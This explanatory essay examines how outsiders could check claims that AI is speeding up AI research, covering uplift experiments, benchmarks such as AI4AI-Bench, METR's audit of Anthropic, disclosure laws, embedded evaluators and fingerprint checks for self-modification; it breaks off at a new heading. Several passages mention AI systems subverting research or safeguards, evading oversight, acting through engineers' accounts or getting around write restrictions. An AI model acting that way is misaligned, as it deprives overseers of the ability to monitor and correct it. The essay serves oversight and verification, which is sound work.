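To measure uplift properly, a company would draw research projects at random from one pool and assign them to comparable teams, some using AI and some not. Each team would have the same compute, and the company would record how long each took to reach a result specified in advance. Chan and colleagues include such randomised comparisons among their metrics, and say these take significantly more effort than surveys or benchmark tests.

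To find out whether uplift grows, the company would repeat the test with successive model generations, keeping the research tasks, the staff and the compute the same. Let *T*₀ be the average time without AI and *T*ₙ the time with generation *n*. The uplift from that generation is

*S*ₙ = *T*₀ / *T*ₙ,

and the question is whether *S*₁ < *S*₂ < *S*₃, and so on. This is the swap test for self-editing agents on a larger scale, with whole models in place of improvers.

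The controls matter because a growing AI company changes in several ways at once. With twice as many chips, it can run more experiments and train larger models, so its progress might speed up even if AI did none of the research. Hiring has a similar effect. The choice of tasks can also mislead, because researchers give AI the tasks it does well, and a speed-up on those is weak evidence of a speed-up on the others. The test should therefore cover whole projects, from choosing an approach to deciding whether to believe the result.

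Even this test is limited because it holds the tasks fixed, while the problems a company faces with its next model may be harder than those it has already solved. Uplift could then grow without progress speeding up. Whether this would happen is a central question in arguments about takeoff speed.

None of the available evidence comes from a test with all these controls. Each piece covers part of the problem.

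### Fifty-two times faster on one task

Anthropic's training-code task is the closest thing to a swap test that a leading developer has published. The goal and the checks stayed fixed, so the rise in speedup from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 shows that later models are much better at speeding up such code.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold results as a real-world training speed-up. In September 2026 the company still found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI development as a whole. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's testing, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

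Amdahl's law explains most of the difference. Suppose this kind of optimisation takes 5 percent of the time needed to develop a model. Making it 3 times faster speeds up the whole process by 3.4 percent, and making it 52 times faster speeds up the process by 5.2 percent. The extra gain is less than two percentage points because nearly all the remaining time is spent on other work.

The same pattern explains why AlphaEvolve's 23 percent faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. By the formula, that kernel must have accounted for about 5 percent of training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 percent.

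The starting point also matters, since code that skilled engineers have tuned for years leaves less room for improvement than a test program. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI4AI-Bench* that once a kernel uses everything the chip can deliver, rewriting it can't make it any faster.

Speeding up one step moves the delay to another, as Anthropic found with code review. Its staff also have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

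### Can agents improve how models learn?

A faster kernel saves time on the training runs that use it, while a better training algorithm, the rule for how a model learns from its data, gets more capability out of the same compute in every later run. Chi and colleagues argue that most of any compounding gains from recursive self-improvement must come from better training algorithms. They built AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents can design such algorithms.

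Each of its ten tasks starts with the code from a research project, including a working training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one high-end chip to rewrite the code, and can check its ideas against a quick substitute measure as often as it likes. A program then runs the rewritten code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a fixed evaluator, which the agent never had access to, scores the resulting model. The original algorithm goes through the same procedure with the same resources, so any difference in score comes from the code.

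On the benchmark's scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the original algorithm's result, and 1 is the best possible score, such as getting every question right. Chi and colleagues tested 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, which averaged 0.166. The strongest system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm's result to a perfect score. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the code worse.

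The low scores don't show that people would do better, because the benchmark has no human baseline and a perfect score may be impossible for anyone to achieve. The agents' choices about what to change are more informative. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like training budgets and settings without changing how the model learns, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the learning rule or the data, and averaged 0.226. Part of the gap may be because stronger systems are more willing to attempt this second kind of change.

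More reasoning effort raised the share of these deeper changes from 8 to 64 percent and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Higher effort uses more compute because the model does more calculation before it acts. Comparing a new model at high effort with an old one at low effort would therefore measure the combined effect of the better model and the extra compute. With effort held equal, AI4AI-Bench could serve as a swap test for this part of the research, since later models can attempt the same tasks on the same chip.

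### Can agents do a whole project?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research questions that, unlike the tasks in AI4AI-Bench, come without a score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for chips, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same questions as the original researchers without seeing what they found.

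The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them based on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

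Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and got a similar result, so the first scaffold is less likely to explain the low grades. Two papers are still a very small sample. The original authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but the grades weren't close to acceptance.

In the formula, the slow part, 1 − *p*, still includes choosing a direction, noticing that the evidence is too thin, and starting again. But the experiment tested delegation with no human help, so it doesn't measure uplift. If a researcher had stepped in when the agent dropped its best idea, she might have finished a good paper much sooner than she could have alone.

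### Naam's reading of the OpenAI data

OpenAI published a chart of how often its models completed research tasks with and without human help, which gives outsiders some data on real work inside a laboratory. The futurist Ramez Naam analysed the chart in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026. He reports that the models succeeded without intervention 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, the models could complete tasks of up to about 15 minutes 80 percent of the time, and that July looked much like the period as a whole.

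Benchmarks suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than OpenAI's data indicates. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete coding tasks of about three hours with 80 percent reliability. Naam estimates about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol by extrapolating from a general index of AI capability, which is 16 times the length he finds in OpenAI's data. In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adds that the length in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

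Naam acknowledges that the comparison is between different tasks. It is still good evidence that a model's benchmark results overstate how long it can work alone on real research, but it is weaker evidence about whether models speed up that research. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the models, and if they give a better model harder 15-minute tasks, its success rate can stay flat while it does more useful work. A day-long task that the model finishes in an hour with one correction also counts as needing human help, even though using the model saved most of the day.

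Naam calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This estimate depends on his assumptions about diminishing returns as well as on the OpenAI data.

### Asking developers and timing them

Companies also measure how much more their staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

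In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff answering informal Slack polls put the speed-up from the latest model as high as 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

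METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. If every researcher prepares experiments four times as fast but the chips can't run any more of them than before, the extra experiments wait in a queue and results come no faster. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised another staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

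METR's own randomised experiment, published in 2025, gives reason to distrust such estimates. Experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed AI had made them faster.

That result concerns the tools of early 2025, and updating it has become harder because the experiment needs developers who will do some of their tasks without AI. METR (2026) reported in its February update that a minority now declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put some people off. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound, and that the problem would get worse as developers came to expect more from AI.

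A company that tried to measure uplift on its own research would meet the same resistance. Researchers who haven't written code themselves for months would also be slow without AI partly because they are out of practice, so the measured *T*₀ would be too long. But the company can test whether uplift is growing without asking anyone to work without AI. *S*ₙ₊₁ is greater than *S*ₙ whenever *T*ₙ₊₁ is shorter than *T*ₙ, so it can compare teams using the new model with teams using the previous one.

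### Has AI progress as a whole sped up?

You can also measure how fast the models improve, instead of timing people. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

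In another analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On this index, progress in public models sped up in 2024 and has continued at a fairly steady pace since.

AI doing AI research can't explain much of the acceleration in 2024. At Anthropic, for instance, Claude wrote very little of the merged code before February 2025. The steady pace since then doesn't show that AI has no effect, because progress might have slowed without AI's help if new ideas are getting harder to find. The index reflects the combined result of more compute, more staff, new methods and AI assistance, so you can't infer AI's contribution from its slope.

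METR tried to separate these causes in its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and included models that the company had not released. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

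The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR suggests the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison.

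METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by someone who works at OpenAI, reports some sceptics' objection that the growth in Anthropic's capabilities seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. The two claims are partly compatible, because compute can drive much of the progress in both periods without explaining why progress sped up between them. But METR's finding is about training compute, and a developer can also spend more on experiments. Outsiders can't settle the matter from METR's redacted report.

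If METR's guess is right, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which by itself would make development about 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier period. That is more than the ceiling of 1.35 for work that Claude leads, but the figures need not conflict, because a modest speed-up on nearly all the work can raise the overall speed more than a large speed-up on one task. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work in August. If 90 percent of working time went 1.9 times faster, the formula would give an overall speed-up of about 1.7.

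### Is the speed-up growing?

Within about six weeks, published estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and then to METR's 1.9. This rise doesn't establish compounding, because the three figures don't measure successive generations. The first is a minimum, and METR says its estimate is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's confidence interval also includes both earlier figures.

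METR's attribution is better evidence that uplift has grown. Researchers already had some help from AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so if AI caused most of the acceleration since then, it must be adding more to the pace now than it did in that period. Anthropic appears to expect uplift to keep growing. Shortly before METR published, the company said in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

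But the case for growth depends on comparing two periods and guessing at causes. A single large improvement in the models could have raised uplift once, and uplift might then level off. thezvi, who expects rapid acceleration, accepts that the scores of public models alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation, but most of the evidence about them is confidential. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

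Testing several generations of models on the same projects would distinguish a one-time jump in research speed from continuing growth. Anthropic already repeats its training-code task with every release. It could do the same with a fixed set of whole research projects, giving each new model and the one before it to comparable teams with equal compute. It could then publish how long the projects took without revealing what they were about.

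## Checking a developer's claim from outside

A developer could publish results like these, but outsiders can't produce them because the records that would settle a claim about an outer loop are private. These include the history of the training code, the logs of successful and failed experiments, the division of chips between agents and people, and the unreleased models. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can observe industrial practice only through what laboratories publish, so the most advanced work is especially hard to see.

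Well-informed outsiders have misjudged the pace as a result. According to thezvi, the METR team that went into Anthropic in August 2026 did not expect to find substantial acceleration. METR changed its mind because of what it saw inside, and by the end of October it estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He may still be right, since the top of his forecast matches the bottom of METR's range.

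### Other causes of the same signs

What outsiders mostly see is better models arriving sooner. A working outer loop would produce this, but so would several other things.

A developer's faster progress may come from using more compute. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.6 with the much stronger Mythos Preview two months later. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that Mythos was a single data point, and that the jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that can't be sustained. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but only because Anthropic showed it the figures.

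Hiring could also explain faster progress, since a larger team can try more ideas. Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties estimate researcher headcount from public sources. But a headcount doesn't show who had the important ideas. METR also saw internal records that attributed progress to particular people.

A company can also release a backlog of models at once. If, in a single month, Anthropic released the three unreleased models that METR described, a chart of models by release date would show a burst of progress that month, although the work took much longer. Plotting the models by the date training ended would remove this distortion, but outsiders usually don't know that date.

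Finally, the company may have tuned its models more closely to the benchmarks, for example by training them on similar tasks. Scores then rise faster than the models' general ability. Testers can check for this by writing questions the company has never seen. If a model does much worse on these than on equally hard questions from the benchmark, tuning is a likely reason.

These causes can act together, and a loop can strengthen some of them. For example, if agents make experiments easier to design, the company has more reason to buy chips to run them on.

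### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule shows how far these other causes weaken the evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a developer runs a structured outer loop, and *E* a piece of evidence. Then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose you start by giving *H* a probability of 0.3. You then learn that the company's benchmark scores are rising faster than before. This has a probability of 0.8 if there is a loop and 0.5 if there isn't, because compute, hiring, a backlog or tuning could also explain it. The new probability is

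(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41.

Now suppose that, instead of benchmark scores, you have an auditor's report on the company's logs. The auditor found that agents' changes regularly pass a fixed test and enter the next model's training. This also has a probability of 0.8 if there is a loop, but only 0.05 if there isn't. The result is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87.

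A company with a self-improvement loop would be equally likely to have the logs and the benchmark trend, but the logs are much stronger evidence because a company without a loop would hardly ever have them. A second benchmark with the same trend would add little, since anything that inflated the first score probably inflated the second too.

### Reasons to claim too much or too little

A company that seems close to automating its own research appeals to investors and recruits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR published its assessment in the same month that Anthropic planned to go public, in what could be the largest share offering ever. Anthropic therefore has a reason to welcome a headline saying that progress has doubled in speed.

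Developers also have reasons to disclose less. Reports of rapid acceleration make regulation more likely, and rivals can learn from them which methods are worth copying. Such reports may also trigger a company's own safety rules. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97,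 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to 2. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

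This shows that companies don't always exaggerate their progress, though it doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Readers can judge a claim better by asking who it is for and what the company would like that audience to believe. Admitting rapid acceleration in a safety report goes against the company's interest in that setting, so a figure given there deserves more weight than the same figure in a recruitment talk.

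### Public benchmarks, company reports and re-runs

Outsiders can check public benchmark trends without any inside access. These trends can show that publicly available models are improving, and roughly how fast, but not why. They overstate progress when developers tune models to the benchmarks, and understate it when developers hold back their best models.

Company reports contain figures that no outsider could collect. They record what a company claims, so others can hold it to the claim later. But readers can't confirm that the company counted correctly or that it also published the unflattering results.

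Outsiders can sometimes infer more from a published figure than the company does. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality. According to Anthropic's own report, quoted in The Decoder, code written by Claude was "somewhat worse than human-written code at Anthropic in late 2025".

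Staff surveys are even harder to use without details of how they were conducted. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the employees answered and how long they spent on it. It also proposes that Anthropic publish considered estimates from named leaders, based on a precise definition of acceleration. If the company doesn't think a survey means much, it should say so or leave the survey out. Otherwise readers may treat the result as evidence even though the company doesn't.

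Companies can also report a long series of measurements. In the second half of November, OpenAI released data on how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how poorly they predict text, had changed over time. Such data could show a change in the pace of training that public benchmarks miss, but not whether AI research caused it.

If a developer releases the code and the model, another group can confirm a published result by repeating the experiment, with more runs or new tasks. Weco's swap test is a good candidate for repetition because three runs per side left it inconclusive.

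Outsiders can usually test only the models a leading laboratory has released. They can ask a model to speed up training code, or give it unpublished research questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did. These tests show what the model can do, not how the company uses it. A model may fail these tests but succeed inside the company, where researchers have a stronger version and far more compute to spend on each task. It may also pass them even though the company's own engineers use it only as an assistant.

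### What the law makes developers disclose

Some laws now require developers to disclose information about their internal use of models, but mainly to address catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

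Outsiders can use the published framework to confirm which procedures a developer has committed to. The summaries would reveal more about what happened, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and give a reason.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose how much of its research is done by AI, or whether changes made by agents enter the next model. A company could therefore comply fully while running a nearly closed loop that it had assessed as safe. Readers can't conclude that a company hasn't automated its research just because its framework doesn't mention automation.

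New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act largely follows California's approach but gives developers less time, 72 hours, to report safety incidents. These reports could reveal a self-improvement loop that has gone wrong, but the incident-reporting rule doesn't require developers to disclose one that is working as intended.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the subject more directly. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. When signatories look for serious risks from the most capable models, they have to consider a list of capabilities. The list includes the ability to automate AI research and development, which roughly corresponds to the outer form,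 and the ability to self-improve or modify the environment in which the model runs, which roughly corresponds to the inner form.

Signatories to the EU's AI code of practice report their risk assessments to the AI Office, so officials can see more than the public does. The main report is due when a model goes on the European market. By then the model may have spent months doing research inside the company, and there may be no such report at all for a model that never goes on the market. The code covers a model's capabilities and the risks that follow from them, so even a full report needn't describe how the developer organises its research.

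Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting on AI research. They suggest starting with how companies divide their compute, the capital share of research spending, the use of AI in major decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research. Governments could publish industry-wide totals without revealing any company's figures to its rivals. The totals would show whether automation was spreading, but they couldn't confirm a single company's claim.

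Anthropic warned in the filing for its share offering that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. This carries more weight than a blog post because a company can face liability for misleading investors. But lawyers also include many warnings in such filings about things that never happen.

Courts and legislatures can demand internal records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit about incidents would mostly uncover records of failures, which are a poor guide to how the rest of the research works. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report.

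### What an auditor can see

An auditor gets access to private records, usually for a limited time and to answer agreed questions. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims this way. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR had access to unpublished material and still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A careful reader might have found gaps in the argument without this access, but could not have checked whether the unpublished material filled them.

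For the October assessment, METR received much more. The passages that thezvi quotes from its report list the following, among other data:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- historical gains in the efficiency of algorithms
- training compute
- headcount
- surveys of AI's effect on each team
- spending over time on running agents
- internal documents on research contributions that AI made autonomously

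With records like these, an auditor can test each rival explanation. She could also look for the stronger signs of a structured loop, such as agents' compute budgets and how accepted changes reach the next model.

METR's access still had limits. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic employees worked closely with METR, collecting data and doing analysis. They were probably the best qualified to help, but an auditor who depends on a company's staff to find and explain the records may miss whatever they overlook or prefer to leave out. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access to it did not settle the question.

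The public sees even less because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". This is a serious reason, because a faster race between laboratories would increase the risks METR worries about. But a company that wanted to hide weak evidence could give the same reason.

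An audit is weakened more when a company removes evidence before the auditor sees it than when it redacts the report afterwards. Suppose that, in the Bayes example, the company chooses which logs to show. Convincing logs might then have a probability of 0.3 even without a loop, because the company could pick out its one good project. The final probability of a loop falls from 0.87 to 0.53. If the auditor sees everything and the company redacts the report afterwards, the auditor's conclusion is as well founded as before, but readers have to trust the auditor. METR is easier to trust because it takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they do give it free use of their models.

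### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer than a visiting auditor, with access closer to an employee's. She could follow an agent's proposal from the first log entry to the next model's training, ask the engineer who approved it why, and return a month later to check whether the same thing had happened again. That could confirm that a loop is a standing process, which an auditor has to infer from records. She still couldn't measure uplift without a controlled experiment. Her findings could mislead if she saw only some of the teams or came to share her colleagues' assumptions.

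On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like this. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same for his company. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside evaluation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and who they would report to.

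Anthropic first named Accenture, a large consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory it assesses, a standard Accenture clearly doesn't meet.

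Anthropic later gave six METR researchers employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on AI risk. The company has given up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

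METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission, while those at the lowest conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. These terms are much better than those for the October assessment, when Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The exception for model architecture could still matter, because a new architecture designed by AI would be among the most important things a self-improvement loop could produce.

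OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the programme's first assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether models have tried to do so when used inside the company. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.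 Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily discussion takes place, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models most likely to be doing its research.

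Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

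The four OpenAI assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None is meant to measure how much of the company's research AI does, or whether that research is speeding up. An assessor might come across evidence of a structured loop while reading training records, but by late November no outsider had been assigned to check OpenAI's "automated research intern" the way METR had examined acceleration at Anthropic.

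### Checking for inner self-modification

To check a claim of inner self-modification, you need to know whether a particular system changed and whether it made the change itself. The basic tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A short program turns a file of any size into a string of characters, and changing even one character or number in the file produces a different string. A check could go as follows:

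1. List every part of the system, including its weights, scaffold code, standing instructions and saved memory.
2. Before the run, compute a fingerprint of each part and give the fingerprints to someone outside the company.
3. During the run, record every change to these files and which account or program made it. Keep the record somewhere the system can't write to.
4. After the run, compute the fingerprints again and compare them.
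5. Test the old and new versions on the same tasks.

If the weights have the same fingerprint as before but the scaffold code doesn't, the record of writes shows whether the agent or an engineer changed the scaffold. If the weights have changed, the record shows whether the running system or a developer's training job started the update. If nothing has changed, the system may have learned something during the session but hasn't kept it.

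The record of changes has to identify the agent separately, because changes it makes through an engineer's account appear under the engineer's name. A list of write permissions is also useful, because a system without permission to write to its own weights can't have changed them unless it got around the restriction.

A fingerprint can show that a file changed, but not by how much or whether the model improved. For example, storing the weights in a more compact number format changes the fingerprint but barely affects what the model does. A matching fingerprint shows only that the stored file is the same. A system that uses test-time training can change its weights in working memory and discard the changes when the session ends, so an inspector would also have to check the weights on the running chips.

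A company could publish fingerprints without helping its rivals, because nobody can work out the weights from them, so the objection Anthropic raised about its research data would not apply. But an outsider can't tell from a published fingerprint whether it belongs to the model that is running. To check, someone has to be inside the company to compute the fingerprint or watch the company do it. Checking the record of writes and the list of permissions also requires someone inside.

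Outsiders can run the whole check only if the system's weights and scaffold are both public, because they can then test their own copy. If a company hosts the model, they can only send the same questions at different times and compare the answers. The answers vary by chance, and even a real change could come from an engineer who updated the model or edited its instructions, rather than from the system itself.

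### When there are no public signs

A developer can run an outer loop for months without releasing anything it produced. The Indian Express reports that METR identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so a company can keep a model hidden from the public for years. Inner self-modification can be just as hidden, since an agent can rewrite its own scaffold on an internal server while customers use a different version.

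The absence of public signs is therefore weak evidence that there is no loop. Suppose the starting probability is again 0.3 and the developer keeps its best models to itself. The chance of seeing no faster progress in public might be 0.6 with a loop and 0.7 without one. Seeing no faster progress would then lower the probability of a loop only to about 0.27. If the developer released every model promptly, the chances might be 0.2 and 0.5, as in the first benchmark example, and the same observation would lower the probability to about 0.15.

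## What the distinction changes in arguments about takeoff speed

Confirming that a developer runs an outer loop isn't enough to predict how fast AI will improve. An auditor would also need an argument about what happens as the loop repeats. The best-known argument is Yudkowsky's from 2008, which was about an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. People now apply it to laboratories whose models help build the next models, where some of its premises fail.

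### "Flatline or blow up"

In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection produced human brains and brains produced technology, but the technology never redesigned the way brains learn. An AI that improved its own low-level algorithms would be changing how it learns, so each gain would improve the algorithms that produce further gains. He expected a complicated chain of causes that feeds back into itself in this way to "either flatline or blow up". A gradual takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect this.

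The commenter Phil Goetz called this the most important and most controversial claim in the argument, and asked for better support. He wrote that the intuition is convincing only if nothing in the process pushes back against growth, which seemed unlikely to him. Yudkowsky challenged him to name something other than diminishing returns, since he thought the historical record nearly ruled out returns that diminish fast enough. Yudkowsky's own example was that governments and bureaucracies expand in good times and get in the way of growth. He attributed this to people's foolishness and conflicting incentives, said an AI wouldn't have this problem inside itself, and asked why it wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism".

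Hanson objected to the method because you can describe almost any new thing as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar. Growth through one channel has sometimes opened others, and he asked how different an AI improving its own architecture would be. Yudkowsky replied that if your description is too coarse to include the new feedback loop, you can't use it to extrapolate old trends past the point where the loop begins. He compared doing so to extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

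Yudkowsky is right that old trends don't limit a new kind of feedback. But the existence of feedback doesn't tell you how strong it is. Suppose a system's level *S* grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *c·S*ᵖ.

If *p* is greater than 1, *S* reaches infinity in a finite time. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and landing on that value would indeed be a coincidence. If *p* is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls, but *S* need not come close to flattening out. With *p* = ½, *S* eventually grows with the square of time. And if *p* is only slightly above 1, growth can look exponential for years. So a gradual takeoff is possible across a much wider range of *p* than Yudkowsky's phrase suggests.

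### Which premises survive in an outer loop

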